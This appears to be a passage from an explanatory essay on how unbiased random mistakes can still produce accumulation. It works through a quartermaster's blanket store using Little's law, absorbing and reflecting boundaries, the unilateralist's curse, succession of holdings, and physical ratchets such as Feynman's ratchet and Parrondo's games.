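Little's law requires a finite average lifetime, but the average can be infinite even when every lifetime ends. For example, the chance that a surplus blanket is still in the store after s weeks might be s^(−α) from the first week on, with α between 0 and 1. If α is one half, half of the surplus blankets remain after 4 weeks, a tenth after 100 weeks and a hundredth after 10,000. Every blanket eventually leaves, but the average lifetime is the area under this curve, which is infinite.

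Lifetimes of this kind arise when a gain becomes less likely to be lost the longer it has lasted. Under the formula, the chance of losing it in a given week is about α divided by its age in weeks. If α is one half, a blanket that has been there for 10 weeks has roughly a 5 per cent chance of going in the next week, and one that has been there for 100 weeks has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance.

Resnick and Rootzén show that the expected number of items still present then grows in proportion to

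λt^(1−α)/(1−α).

With α at one half and ten mistaken gains a week, the store holds about 190 surplus blankets after 100 weeks and about 390 after 400. The surplus roughly doubles each time the number of weeks quadruples. Since the number of missing blankets stays near 20, the total keeps growing and never reaches a plateau. But unlike a steady drift, its growth slows, from one blanket a week in week 100 to one every ten weeks in week 10,000.

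Resnick and Rootzén studied this case because the sizes of computer files, which determine how long transmissions last, seemed to follow such curves. They cite estimates of α between 0.4 and 0.6 for files on several web servers. Their own plots use files from the November 1994 portion of a Boston University study, for which the estimate was about 0.66. The estimate for all five months of that study, however, was 1.05, and the average is finite when α is above 1. They also warn that real networks have controls and resets that prevent unbounded growth, so the model describes only what happens before those take effect.

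The line at α = 1 probably matters little in practice. At α = 1.05, a surplus blanket stays for 21 weeks on average, and Little's law gives a plateau of 210 surplus blankets, close to the 200 in the earlier example. But the store would hold only about 51 after 100 weeks and would take more than 7,000 years to reach half the plateau, so people at the camp would only ever see slow growth.

### Correction that grows with the stock

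The surplus plateaus because the number of blankets leaving each week rises as the surplus grows. In the drifting camp, that number does not rise, because people reverse a mistake at once or never and so leave the existing surplus in place.

Suppose that somebody begins to. Let S now stand for the surplus over the original 400, let d be the drift, and let a storekeeper send back a fraction k of the surplus every week. The average surplus then changes at the rate

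dS/dt = d − kS.

If a fraction k of the surplus S is returned each week, the surplus rises while the weekly drift d is larger than kS, falls while d is smaller, and settles at d/k. With ten mistakes of each kind a week, of which 90 per cent of the gains and 60 per cent of the losses are permanent, the drift is 3 blankets a week. If a storekeeper returns 1 per cent of the surplus each week, it levels off at 300 blankets and takes about 69 weeks to get halfway there. Returning 2 per cent would halve the plateau to 150.

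The storekeeper's effort has to grow with the surplus, though. If he can return no more than two blankets a week, the surplus still grows by one a week indefinitely. With a limit of four a week, he could prevent a surplus from building up. A fixed capacity for correction therefore slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it unless that capacity exceeds the drift.

Occasional clean-ups produce a plateau, as continuous ones do. *Diffusion with stochastic resetting in the presence of a delta killing trap* (2026) includes the case of a particle that drifts steadily in one direction, jostled at random, and returns to its starting point at random moments. The particle's position settles into a stable distribution however strong the drift. Its average distance from the start is the drift multiplied by the average time between returns. If the camp clears out its whole surplus at unpredictable times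 that average one a year, a drift of 3 blankets a week leaves an average surplus of 156. Clearing it out on the same date every year leaves an average of 78. The average is higher with random timing because some gaps are very long and the surplus keeps growing until they end.

*Partial versus total resetting for Lévy flights in d dimensions* (2025) treats incomplete returns, which shrink the distance by a fixed proportion instead of reducing it to zero, and finds that they also lead to a stable distribution. If each of the camp's unpredictable clean-ups removed half of the surplus, the surplus would still level off, at an average of 312 blankets, twice as many as with full clean-ups.

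Genome size may be an example from nature. Copying errors both add and remove DNA. Petrov (2002), in *Mutational Equilibrium Model of Genome Size Evolution*, proposes that animals lose DNA mainly through frequent small deletions and gain it mainly through rarer long insertions. A genome twice as long has twice as many places where a deletion can occur, so losses rise in proportion to its length, G. Gains appear to rise only as the fourth root of G. Gains and losses are therefore equal at some length, and the genome stays near that length even if natural selection favours no particular size.

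The fourth root comes from data on fruit flies, a nematode worm, crickets, mammals and grasshoppers, in which the amount of non-gene DNA varied roughly as D^(−1.3), where D is the rate of loss through small deletions per unit of length. If gains are proportional to G^(1/4) and losses to D × G, they balance when G is proportional to D^(−4/3), which is close to the observed pattern. The fruit flies lost DNA about 75 times as fast as the grasshoppers and had about a hundredth as much DNA in total.

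Petrov acknowledges that five data points are few, and the balance could hold only over very long periods, since the maize genome doubled within 3 million years. Pie, in *Evolution of genome size*, argues that the pattern is largely an artefact, because related species resemble each other through shared ancestry and so are not independent cases. If so, the genome data lend the theory little support. The reasoning about deletions still illustrates well how correction can strengthen as the stock grows, without anyone deciding that it should.

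### Gains that bring further gains

A larger stock may also attract more. Suppose that a bigger store needs more clerks and that each clerk makes the same symmetric mistakes as the quartermaster. The number of mistakes now rises with the surplus, and so does the drift. If each surplus blanket brings in b more per week on average, the equation becomes

dS/dt = d + bS − kS.

While k exceeds b, the surplus settles at d/(k − b). With a drift of 3 blankets a week, b at 1 per cent and k at 2 per cent, this plateau is 300 blankets, and it rises to 3,000 if k falls to 1.1 per cent. When k equals b, there is no plateau and the surplus grows by 3 a week. When k is below b, the growth compounds. With k at half a per cent, the surplus reaches about 7,500 after ten years, compared with 1,560 from drift alone, and eventually doubles every 139 weeks. A modest relaxation of control can therefore have a very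 large effect that is hardly visible at first.

Biologists know this as a population with immigration. In *Population Processes with Immigration* (2018), each individual reproduces at one constant rate and dies at another, and newcomers arrive steadily from outside. If deaths outpace births, the population approaches a finite size that depends on the flow of newcomers. If births outpace deaths, it grows exponentially, and newcomers soon add little to the growth. *A multispecies birth-death-immigration process and its diffusion approximation* (2014) states that such a population settles into a stable distribution if and only if the birth rate is below the death rate.

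For the camp, this means the original asymmetry between gains and losses matters mainly at the start. The average still needs some asymmetry, however slight, to rise. If d were zero and shortages of blankets grew as readily as surpluses, the average would stay at 400 while individual camps moved rapidly away from it in both directions.

The strength of such reinforcement is hard to measure from observation alone, since people who gain more may simply be better at gaining. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, avoided this problem by giving awards at random to some of the most productive 1 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. The recipients became 60 per cent more productive than the others and six times as likely to receive further awards from the community. Chance gains therefore brought more gains, but in a later set of experiments,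 described in Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success*, larger initial boosts produced no more subsequent success than small ones. Compounding would require the extra gains to grow with the stock, which they did not do in these experiments.

Studies of research grants give similar results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later accumulated more than twice as much money as those just below it. The winners had more resources for applying again, and the losers tended to stop competing. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that early grants in the United Kingdom also led to more research income later, but made no other difference to academic output among applicants as a whole. These findings establish that b is above zero,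 but none of them measures k, the rate at which such advantages fade, which is needed to tell whether the advantages compound or level off.

Reinforcement can also be too weak to compound because the number of acts per week may not grow. *Memory-induced anomalous dynamics* (2010) studies a walker that picks one of its past steps at random each time, then repeats it with probability p, reverses it with probability q or stands still. On average, the walker moves in the direction of its first step, and its distance from the start grows with time as t^(p−q) if p is larger than q. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.2, the distance grows as the square root of time. Each step strengthens the habit, but by less as the history gets longer, and the walker never takes more than one step at a time.

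That walker also differs from what physicists call a persistent random walk, in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the one before. "Persistence" there refers to the walker's direction, not to how long a step's effect lasts. If runs in both directions have the same average length, the walker is still certain to return to its start. *The one-dimensional asymmetric persistent random walk* (2017) finds that if the average lengths differ, the walker has some chance of never returning.

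The table shows what happens when mistakes in both directions are equally frequent and equally large. In every row except the first, gains outlast losses. If losses outlast gains, the plateaus, slowing growth and steady drift all apply in reverse, unless the stock runs out first.

| Condition | Change in the average stock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses have the same chance of surviving to any given age | None | Cancellation |
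| Every effect lapses, and the mean lifetimes τ_G and τ_L are finite | Settles at λ(τ_G − τ_L) | Plateau |
| Some gains would be permanent, but people remove a fraction k of the surplus each week | Settles at d/k | Plateau |
| Every gain lapses, but the chance of survival falls only as s^(−α) with 0 < α < 1, and losses have a finite mean lifetime | Grows as t^(1−α) | Slowing growth |
| A larger fraction of gains than of losses is permanent, and nobody removes the accumulated surplus | Grows as λ(p_G − p_L)t | Steady drift |
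| Each surplus unit brings in new ones at a rate b that exceeds the rate of removal k | Grows as e^((b−k)t) | Compounding |

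## Floors and points of no return

The fair walk assumes that the stock has no limits. With limits, the stock may build up or vanish for good even if mistakes in both directions are equally frequent, large and lasting. The outcome depends on whether the stock can recover from being empty and whether some level of success is irreversible.

### A floor that the stock can leave

A *reflecting floor* is a lower limit that the stock cannot fall below but can rise from again. Suppose that many stores start empty and that each mistake is equally likely to be an order, which adds a blanket, or a gift, which removes one. After the first mistake, half the stores hold one blanket and the other half still hold none, because they had nothing to give away. The average is half a blanket. At the second mistake, the stores with one blanket go up to two or back to none, so their average does not change. The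 empty stores go up to one or stay empty, so their average rises by half a blanket. Since they are half of all the stores, the overall average rises by a quarter, to 0.75. After the third mistake it is 1.

Each mistake thus raises the average by half the chance that the store is empty, and nothing else moves it. As the stores spread out above the floor, that chance shrinks. Adding up all these small rises gives an average stock of about

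√(2n/π),

the same as the average distance of an unrestricted fair walk from its start. Without a floor, the shortages in half the stores offset the surpluses in the other half. The floor removes the shortages.

*Limit theorem for reflected random walks* (2019) distinguishes a floor that resets the stock to zero from one that makes it bounce. If a store with two blankets loses five, the first kind leaves it with none and the second with three. When losses are of a single blanket, an empty store with a bouncing floor always goes up to one at the next mistake. *At the Edge of Criticality* (2016) writes each step of the bouncing walk as the original fair step plus an upward correction, which is zero unless the step would have crossed the floor. The choice of floor hardly matters for the quartermasters, because the average stock differs by only about half a blanket in the long run.

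This growth slows down all the time, so it is not drift. The average takes 10,000 mistakes to reach 80 blankets and another 30,000 to reach 160. Every store is also certain to be empty again at some point, however full it becomes. The floor has little effect on a well-stocked camp. If a camp starts with 400 blankets, the average is still within a hundredth of a blanket of 400 after 10,000 mistakes, and only about 467 after 160,000.

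For stores near the floor, however, the effect can outweigh a slight bias towards losses. If 51 mistakes in 100 are gifts and 49 are orders, a store without limits would run down steadily, but one with a floor that resets it to zero settles at an average of 24.5 blankets. If 60 in 100 are gifts, the average is only 2.

A ceiling has the opposite effect, because a full store cannot take in a mistaken order. A fair walk between a floor of zero and a ceiling of 1,000 eventually becomes equally likely to be at any level, so its average settles at 500. A camp that starts with 400 blankets therefore gains on average, while one that starts with 900 loses. Limits cause accumulation mainly in stocks that start near the bottom of their range, which is why evolutionary biologists have devised tests to distinguish a floor effect from a real tendency to increase.

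### When an empty store closes for good

An *absorbing state* is a state that a process never leaves once it enters. Suppose 1,000 camps start with 10 blankets each, and headquarters permanently closes any camp that runs out. Each mistake at an open camp is equally likely to add or remove one blanket, while a closed camp stays at zero. No mistake changes the expected stock, so the expected average over all 1,000 camps, including closed ones, remains 10 blankets.

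The average over the open camps behaves quite differently. According to *Limit theorems for random walks with absorption* (2018), the chance that a fair walk starting x units above such a state survives n steps is, for large n, about

x√(2/(πn)).

If each camp starts with 10 blankets and makes 10,000 mistakes, 8 per cent of the camps, or about 80, are still open. Since the overall average is unchanged, they must hold nearly all of the original 10,000 blankets, or about 125 each.

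Almost every survivor has gained. *Asymptotic expansions for random walks conditioned to stay positive with arbitrary endpoints* (Tarasov, 2026) cites the result that a survivor's stock divided by √n approaches a Rayleigh distribution. *Mean and Variance of Brownian Motion with Given Final Value* (2019) gives the chance of a value no greater than x under this distribution as 1 − exp(−x²/2). The mean is about 1.25, which again gives an average of 125 blankets, and fewer than one survivor in a hundred holds 10 or fewer.

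An inspector who visits only the open camps will therefore find that stocks have grown more than twelvefold, and may conclude that quartermasters hoard. Checking the individual orders and gifts does not correct the error. The surviving camps' books list about 800,000 mistakes, with some 9,200 more orders than gifts. In books chosen without regard to survival, the typical imbalance would be about 900, so the inspector would seem to have overwhelming evidence of a bias that does not exist. He could avoid this by listing all the camps that existed at the start and counting the closed ones as zero. He could also record only the mistakes that the open camps make from now on, including those of camps that close later.

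This *survivorship* effect depends on how many camps have closed. Tarasov notes that if the starting stock is comparable with √n, the chance of survival approaches a positive limit instead of zero. With 400 blankets and 10,000 mistakes, fewer than one camp in 10,000 closes, so the survivors closely represent all the camps.

### A top with no way down

Now suppose that a camp becomes a permanent depot once its store reaches 100 blankets, after which headquarters can no longer close or reduce it. The camp then has an absorbing state at each end. Working out which one it reaches first is the *gambler's ruin* problem, which Pascal and Huygens studied in the 1650s.

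Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Chicago, solves it by considering only the next step. Let h(i) be the chance that a store with i blankets reaches 100 before 0. The next mistake takes it to i + 1 or i − 1 with equal probability, so

h(i) = ½h(i + 1) + ½h(i − 1).

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line from h(0) = 0 to h(100) = 1. A camp that starts with 10 blankets therefore has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a depot. The same method shows that a camp with i blankets at the start and a top at N makes an average of i(N − i) mistakes before reaching 0 or N, which is 10 × 90 = 900 here. On average, camps that close make about 633 mistakes first, and camps that become depots make 3,300.

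Out of 1,000 such camps, about 900 close and 100 become depots with 100 blankets each. The average is still 10 blankets per camp, but it is a good summary only if a permanent depot matters exactly ten times as much as a temporary camp with 10 blankets. If reaching 100 blankets brings control that nobody can take back, the chance of getting there matters more than the average stock.

Without an upper limit on blankets, every camp would eventually close, since a fair walk is sure to reach zero, but the average wait would be infinite. *STATS217 Lecture2* proves that the average is infinite by adding an upper stopping point, N, which can only shorten the wait, and then raising N without limit. For a camp that starts with 10 blankets, the average shortened wait is 10(N − 10), which grows without bound as N increases.

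If a mistake is a gain with probability p and a loss with probability q, and the two differ, the chance of reaching the top becomes

h(i) = (1 − (q/p)ⁱ)/(1 − (q/p)ᴺ).

A slight bias now makes a great difference, as the table shows for camps that start with 10 blankets. The last column replaces the absorbing state at zero with a reflecting floor, so an empty store always receives a blanket at the next mistake.

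| Chance that a mistake is a gain | Chance of reaching 100 before 0 | Average mistakes until either end | Average mistakes to reach 100 with a reflecting floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.9% | 454 | about 61,900 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 900 | 9,900 |
| 0.51 | 34% | 1,179 | about 3,690 |

With the reflecting floor, the store is certain to reach the top in every row. Ma shows that in the fair case a store with i blankets needs 2i + 1 mistakes on average to reach i + 1 for the first time. This average is one for an empty store and rises by two with each level, because a store that slips back must climb again through levels it has already passed. Summing from level 10 to level 99 gives an average of 100² − 10² = 9,900 mistakes to get from 10 blankets to 100.

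The certainty comes from repeated attempts. A store that has just risen from zero to one blanket has a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100 before it is empty again. If an empty store closes for good, most camps fail on their first attempt and never get another. If it can always start again, it will eventually reach 100, after about a hundred attempts on average, even though its mistakes are unbiased.

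But this certainty may not matter in practice. With 45 gains to every 55 losses, a store with a reflecting floor is still certain to reach 100 blankets eventually, but this takes about 26 billion mistakes on average. A small bias towards losses makes reaching the top take several times as long, and a moderate one makes it take too long for any real camp.

### Irreversible acts that any one agent can take

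Sometimes a single act leads straight to an absorbing state. Suppose that 100 quartermasters share a fund and that any one of them can sign a perpetual lease on a warehouse that binds them all. Each has a 1 per cent chance of signing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them signs is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

One quartermaster who runs the same risk every week for 100 weeks faces the same chance. A mistaken refusal, however, is not final as long as a colleague can still sign.

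Independent errors tend to cancel when added together, as in a combined stock of blankets, but they give an irreversible act such as signing a lease more separate chances to occur. If all the quartermasters instead follow one manual so closely that they either all sign or all refuse, their errors are shared, and the chance of a mistaken lease falls to 1 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines a version in which the errors are in judgment. Several agents can each undertake a project that affects everyone. They all care only about the common good, and the project's value does not depend on who undertakes it. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. An agent acts if its estimate is positive, and the project goes ahead if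 any one agent acts.

If the project's true value is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty. If the true value is +1, each agent has the same 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project harmful, but the group misses the opportunity only if every agent makes that mistake. With four agents, the chance of that is about 0.06 per cent. Individual errors are symmetric, yet a group of four is nearly 800 times as likely to act mistakenly as to mistakenly hold back, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

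The direction reverses when any one agent can block a project, and the group does too little instead of too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Likewise, a stock tends to grow if any one agent can irreversibly add to it, and to disappear if any one agent can irreversibly destroy it.

If one agent's mistake is irreversible, the other agents can't correct it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The problem is milder when an act is easy to undo, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that the agents may still waste resources undoing each other's work.

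*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that sensible agents would not act on their own estimates alone. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case all the others presumably have doubts. So the agent should consider those doubts, even if it cannot ask about them. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, inaction is no longer a sign of doubt, and acting on one's own judgment makes sense again. Applying work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), the essay finds a stable outcome in which agents who favour the project act only some of the time.

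Suppose 15 agents each judge projects correctly 75 per cent of the time, good and bad projects are equally likely, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If each agent acts on their own judgment, at least one of them will undertake 99 per cent of bad projects. If they reason strategically, each acts on a project they favour with the stable probability of about 15 per cent. At least one of them then undertakes 43 per cent of bad projects, but they all pass up 18 per cent of good ones. A majority vote is wrong on under 2 per cent of good projects and under 2 per cent of bad ones.

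Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents can manage the problem, but doubt that people can do the necessary calculations. The objection also applies only to errors of judgment. A quartermaster who carelessly signs the wrong form does not first consider what he could infer from his colleagues' silence, so the 63 per cent figure still holds for careless acts.

Other critics doubt that the imbalance does much harm. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted against prevailing opinion have mostly done good, and that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already restrain such people too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour more conformity, but reply that a tendency to act too often can be real and still do good by offsetting a stronger tendency to act too seldom.

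An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) adds that the good record may partly reflect luck. If the outcomes of past initiatives were correlated, history may amount to a single bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well. Survivorship strengthens this point, because if the bet had ended in extinction, no one would be left to study the record. So although Hornbein's objection to a general rule of conformity is serious, it does not show that people can safely rely on the record when an act is irreversible.

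Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, asks which acts cannot be corrected in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests exist to detect the dangers. One person can decide to proceed, but that decision is not final. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where later checks are weak or missing. This seems the most useful of the replies because the consequences of a mistake depend on whether anyone can still reverse it, and counting the people who could make the mistake gives only its probability.

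### When holdings pass to a successor

Shutdown can be an absorbing state for an agent without being one for its holdings. The agent's loss is total and permanent, but the holdings may be unaffected if they pass to a successor. For example, if headquarters dismisses a quartermaster and hands his full store to a replacement who makes the same unbiased errors, the number of blankets follows the same random walk as before.

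The outcome therefore depends on how much the successor receives. *On reflected Lévy processes with collapse* (2025) studies a stock that cannot fall below zero and of which a random fraction, from none to all, survives each collapse. Unless the whole stock always survives, what remains of the original stock shrinks to nothing as the collapses continue. If every new quartermaster receives 90 per cent of the old store, about 12 per cent of the first one's blankets are left after 20 successions.

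New gains may still keep the stock high. Suppose that each quartermaster adds 50 surplus blankets during his term, for whatever reason. If successors inherit 90 per cent of the surplus, it levels off at 500 blankets, counted at the end of each term. At 99 per cent it levels off at 5,000, and with full inheritance it grows without limit. Shutting down the agent therefore limits accumulation only to the extent that somebody also withdraws what it held. The inherited share may differ greatly between kinds of holding, because money and keys are easy to hand over, whereas personal trust and private knowledge are often lost when the person who had them leaves.

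Succession can even raise the chance of reaching a point of no return. Suppose headquarters dismisses any quartermaster whose store runs out, but appoints a replacement with 10 new blankets instead of closing the camp. Each appointment has a 10 per cent chance of ending with a permanent depot, so reaching one takes ten appointments on average, or 9,000 mistakes, and nine of those ten quartermasters lose their whole stock. Headquarters supplies an average of 100 blankets along the way, exactly as many as the depot finally holds, so the mistakes add nothing on average. The camp is still certain to become a permanent depot eventually, because headquarters restocks it whenever it runs out and cannot undo the depot once it exists.

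## Ratchets in physics: directed motion from undirected noise

A store whose surpluses of blankets last longer than its shortages will fill up, but something has to cause that difference. Physicists have studied one of the simplest candidates, a catch that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. A *ratchet*, in the broad sense, is any mechanism that lets changes through more readily in one direction than in the other, and biologists use the word for evolutionary changes that are hard to undo. Physical ratchets are a good test case because their noise is exactly symmetric.

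### The ratchet and pawl

In 1912 the physicist Marian Smoluchowski imagined a tiny axle in a gas, with paddles at one end and a toothed wheel at the other. Richard Feynman later made the device famous in his lectures. Molecules strike the paddles at random and push the axle both ways equally often. The wheel's teeth are lopsided, like those of a circular saw, and a spring presses a small catch, the pawl, against them. When the wheel turns forwards, the gentle slope of a tooth lifts the pawl, which then drops behind the tooth's steep side and stops the wheel from turning back. The wheel ought therefore to turn only forwards, and it could then lift a small weight using only the heat of the gas.

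That would break the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out steady work from heat at a single temperature. *Brownian motors* (Reimann, 2001) gives the mechanical reason. For molecular collisions to lift the pawl, it must be so small and soft that its own heat shakes it too. It sometimes bounces up by itself, and the wheel can then slip backwards.

*Maxwell's demon and Feynman's ratchet*, a set of lecture slides, compares how often the wheel steps forward and slips back. Lifting the pawl over a tooth takes energy ε. The gas, at temperature T₁, supplies that much through the paddles with a probability proportional to exp(−ε/kT₁), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The pawl, at temperature T₂, jumps that high by itself with a probability proportional to exp(−ε/kT₂). If the temperatures are equal, the probabilities are equal too, so the wheel slips back as often as it steps forward, no matter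 how lopsided its teeth are.

If the temperatures of the gas and the pawl differ, the wheel turns. Suppose ε is five times kT₁. Cooling the pawl to half the gas's absolute temperature makes forward steps about 150 times as common as backward slips. Heating it to twice the gas's temperature makes backward slips about 12 times as common as forward steps.

Bang, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental realization of Feynman's ratchet*, tested all three cases with a silica bead in water at 296 kelvin. A row of nineteen laser traps gave the bead either a sawtooth energy pattern, which represented an engaged pawl, or a flat one, which represented a raised pawl. A computer proposed a switch between the two patterns five times a second. It always accepted switches that lowered the bead's energy, and accepted others with a probability that depended on a chosen "pawl temperature". With the pawl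 at the same temperature as the water, the bead moved an average of −0.1 ± 0.9 micrometres over fifty one-minute runs. The average was +2.1 micrometres with the pawl at 30 kelvin and −4.5 micrometres with the pawl at 3,000 kelvin.

In the one case for which Bang and colleagues give an efficiency, their device turned 0.15 per cent of the heat it took in into work, against a theoretical limit of 90 per cent for an ideal engine. Physics World's *Feynman's ratchet is built at last using 19 optical tweezers* quotes another physicist, Ignacio Martínez, who considers it an "experimental simulation" and not a real engine, since the pawl existed only in software. This objection matters for engineering, but much less for whether noise in a catch can cancel its effect. A test with a physical pawl also found no directed motion at a single temperature. Reimann describes a molecule in which one part served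 as both paddlewheel and ratchet and another as the pawl, and it showed no preferred direction of rotation.

### Two conditions for directed motion

A ball in a gas at a uniform temperature jitters but goes nowhere on average, because every direction is alike. *Symmetries of the ratchet current*, by De Roeck and Maes, considers a lopsided object, which also goes nowhere on average at equilibrium. Any sequence of movements is then exactly as likely as the same sequence in reverse, so a journey to the right is as common as the journey back. The lopsided object drifts only if something also upsets that balance, such as a second gas at a different temperature.

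Directed motion from unbiased noise therefore requires a broken symmetry and a system kept out of equilibrium. Reimann says these two conditions are nearly always enough. Most exceptions occur at particular settings where the motion reverses direction.

Which direction it takes is a separate matter, and according to De Roeck and Maes the second law does not determine it. Jarzynski and Mazonka, in *Feynman's ratchet and pawl*, solved a simplified version of the device exactly. The speed in their solution contains the factor

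exp(−α/T₁) − exp(−α/T₂),

where α sets the height of the teeth and the units make k equal to 1. It is positive when the gas is hotter than the pawl, negative when the pawl is hotter, and zero when they match. The speed also falls to zero if the gas becomes extremely hot, because the bumps are then too small to matter.

### The flashing ratchet

In a flashing ratchet, which has no pawl, particles sit in a row of lopsided valleys that something outside repeatedly switches off and on. In *The flashing Brownian ratchet and Parrondo's paradox*, Ethier and Lee (2017) calculated one cycle for valleys four units apart. A particle starts at the bottom of a valley, one unit from the peak on its right and three units from the peak on its left.

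When the valleys vanish, the particle is equally likely to wander left or right, and after the chosen interval it is typically about 1.5 units from where it started. When the valleys reappear, it slides to the bottom of whichever one it is in. There is a 24 per cent chance that it has passed the near peak and ends up one valley to the right, and a 3 per cent chance that it has passed the far peak and ends up one valley to the left. Otherwise, it slides back to where it began. Its average displacement is about 0.7 units to the right.

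This motion requires switching between the two states. With the valleys off, the particle diffuses evenly, and with them permanently on, its long-run average drift is zero. The switching supplies the energy by lifting any particle that has strayed from the bottom of a valley. If the valleys are off too briefly, few particles get past even the near peak, and if they are off for very long, each cycle takes more time without carrying the particles much further.

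Under a weak force to the left, the particles drift left whether the valleys stay on or stay off, but they can still move right if the valleys flash on and off. Parrondo and Dinís (2014), in *Brownian motion and gambling*, turn this into a puzzle about two losing games.

### Two losing games that win together

In both games, the player bets one euro a turn. In game A, she wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is now a small disadvantage. In game B, she wins with probability 1/10 − ε if her capital is a multiple of three and 3/4 − ε otherwise. With ε at 0.005, she wins 49.5 per cent of the time in game A, and 9.5 or 74.5 per cent of the time in game B, depending on her capital.

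| What she plays | Chance of winning a turn | Expected change after 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Game A only | 49.5% | −€10.00 |
| Game B only | 49.6% | about −€8.70 |
| A or B at random each turn | 50.8% | about +€15.70 |

She loses money at game B because her capital is a multiple of three too often. With 9 euros she will probably lose and drop to 8, and with 8 she will probably win and return to 9. Her capital is therefore a multiple of three on 38.4 per cent of the turns. If that share were one third, she would win 52.8 per cent of the time, but she loses money whenever it is above 37.7 per cent.

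Game A changes her capital regardless of whether it is a multiple of three. Mixing it in lowers the share of game B turns on which her capital is a multiple of three to 34.5 per cent, and she then wins 52.1 per cent of her turns at game B. On average, she gains about 4 cents per turn of B, more than the cent she loses per turn of A. Parrondo and Dinís call this effect the "reorganisation of trends". They also describe a version in which the chance of winning depends on the last two results, so the effect does not require the rule about multiples of three.

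The order of play can eliminate the effect. Ethier and Lee consider the games without the disadvantage ε, so that each is fair in the long run. Mixing them at random wins, and so does repeating any block of A turns followed by any block of B turns. The one exception is alternating single turns of A and B, which breaks even. Ethier and Lee also find pairs of fair games that lose when combined.

In these games, the chance of a gain depends on the stock or on what has just happened, which violates one of the premises for cancellation. A quartermaster's store might run down under either of two sets of rules alone, yet fill up if the camp keeps switching between them. An inspector who tested each set separately would miss this. But switching rules does not always produce growth, because other combinations make the store run down faster.

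### Equal average waits, unequal results

In *Memory-induced active particle ratchets*, Pamulaparthy and Harris (2026) found net movement even when the average waiting times are equal. Their particle steps forwards for a while, then backwards for a while, reversing at random moments and spending half its time in each mode. It waits before each step, and forward and backward waits have the same mean but different distributions. A reversal cancels any wait in progress, and the particle starts a new one.

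Let reversals happen at an average rate r. Let a be the chance that a forward wait ends before the next reversal, and b the same chance for a backward wait. The particle takes an average of a/(1 − a) steps in each forward run and b/(1 − b) in each backward run, and a pair of runs lasts 2/r on average. The average net speed is therefore

(r/2) × [a/(1 − a) − b/(1 − b)].

Suppose every backward wait lasts exactly 10 minutes, while forward waits last 1 minute or 19 with equal probability. Both average 10 minutes, so without reversals the particle would take six steps an hour in either direction. If it reverses every 10 minutes on average, a is 0.53 and b is 0.37, so a forward run contains 1.12 steps on average and a backward run only 0.58. Forward runs contain more steps because most of the one-minute waits finish before a reversal, whereas 63 per cent of the backward waits are interrupted.

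When reversals are rare, the particle moves in whichever direction has waits that vary more relative to their mean. When reversals are frequent, the chance of a very short wait matters most. Pamulaparthy and Harris also give a case with infinite average waits in which the particle moves backwards if reversals are infrequent and forwards if they are frequent.

This is consistent with Little's law, under which the average lifetimes of gains and losses are all one needs to find the plateau, but it is easy to measure the wrong average. Suppose that returning a surplus blanket takes exactly 10 weeks of paperwork, while replacing a missing one takes 1 week or 19 with equal probability. If nothing interrupts the paperwork, gains and losses both last 10 weeks on average and the store stays level. Now suppose staff changes, on average every 10 weeks, send all the paperwork back to the beginning, with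 a fresh chance of a quick or slow replacement each time. Surpluses then last 17.2 weeks on average and shortages 9.0. With ten mistakes of each kind a week, the store settles 82 blankets above its starting level.

An auditor who timed only uninterrupted cases would find no difference between gains and losses. The result also depends on how interruptions work. If a slow replacement remains slow at every restart, the average shortage lasts 29 weeks and the store settles about 118 blankets below its starting level. Therefore, two average times are enough only if they include everything that happens to a gain or a loss before it ends.

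### How far the analogy goes

The pawl shows that unequal retention needs something to maintain it. A rule that seems to favour gains, as lopsided teeth seem to favour forward turns, may have no effect because the mechanism that enforces it fails too often. Delay can be as damaging as noise. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) describes an experiment in which an apparatus tracked a particle and adjusted the forces on it according to its position. The particle climbed an energy slope when the apparatus responded in much less than the roughly 10 milliseconds the particle took to settle after a move. With longer delays, the particle slid down.

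Noise in a camp's procedures would likewise weaken any tendency to keep surpluses. If the camp means to reverse 10 per cent of mistaken gains and 40 per cent of mistaken losses, but an overworked clerk decides half of all cases by tossing a coin, it will reverse 30 per cent of the gains and 45 per cent of the losses. The gap between the two rates falls from 30 percentage points to 15, which halves the drift.

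But halving the drift does not cancel it, and the analogy begins to fail here. The pawl's slips exactly cancel the forward steps because the same heat drives both. A clerk's mistakes and the quartermaster's have no such common cause, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly.

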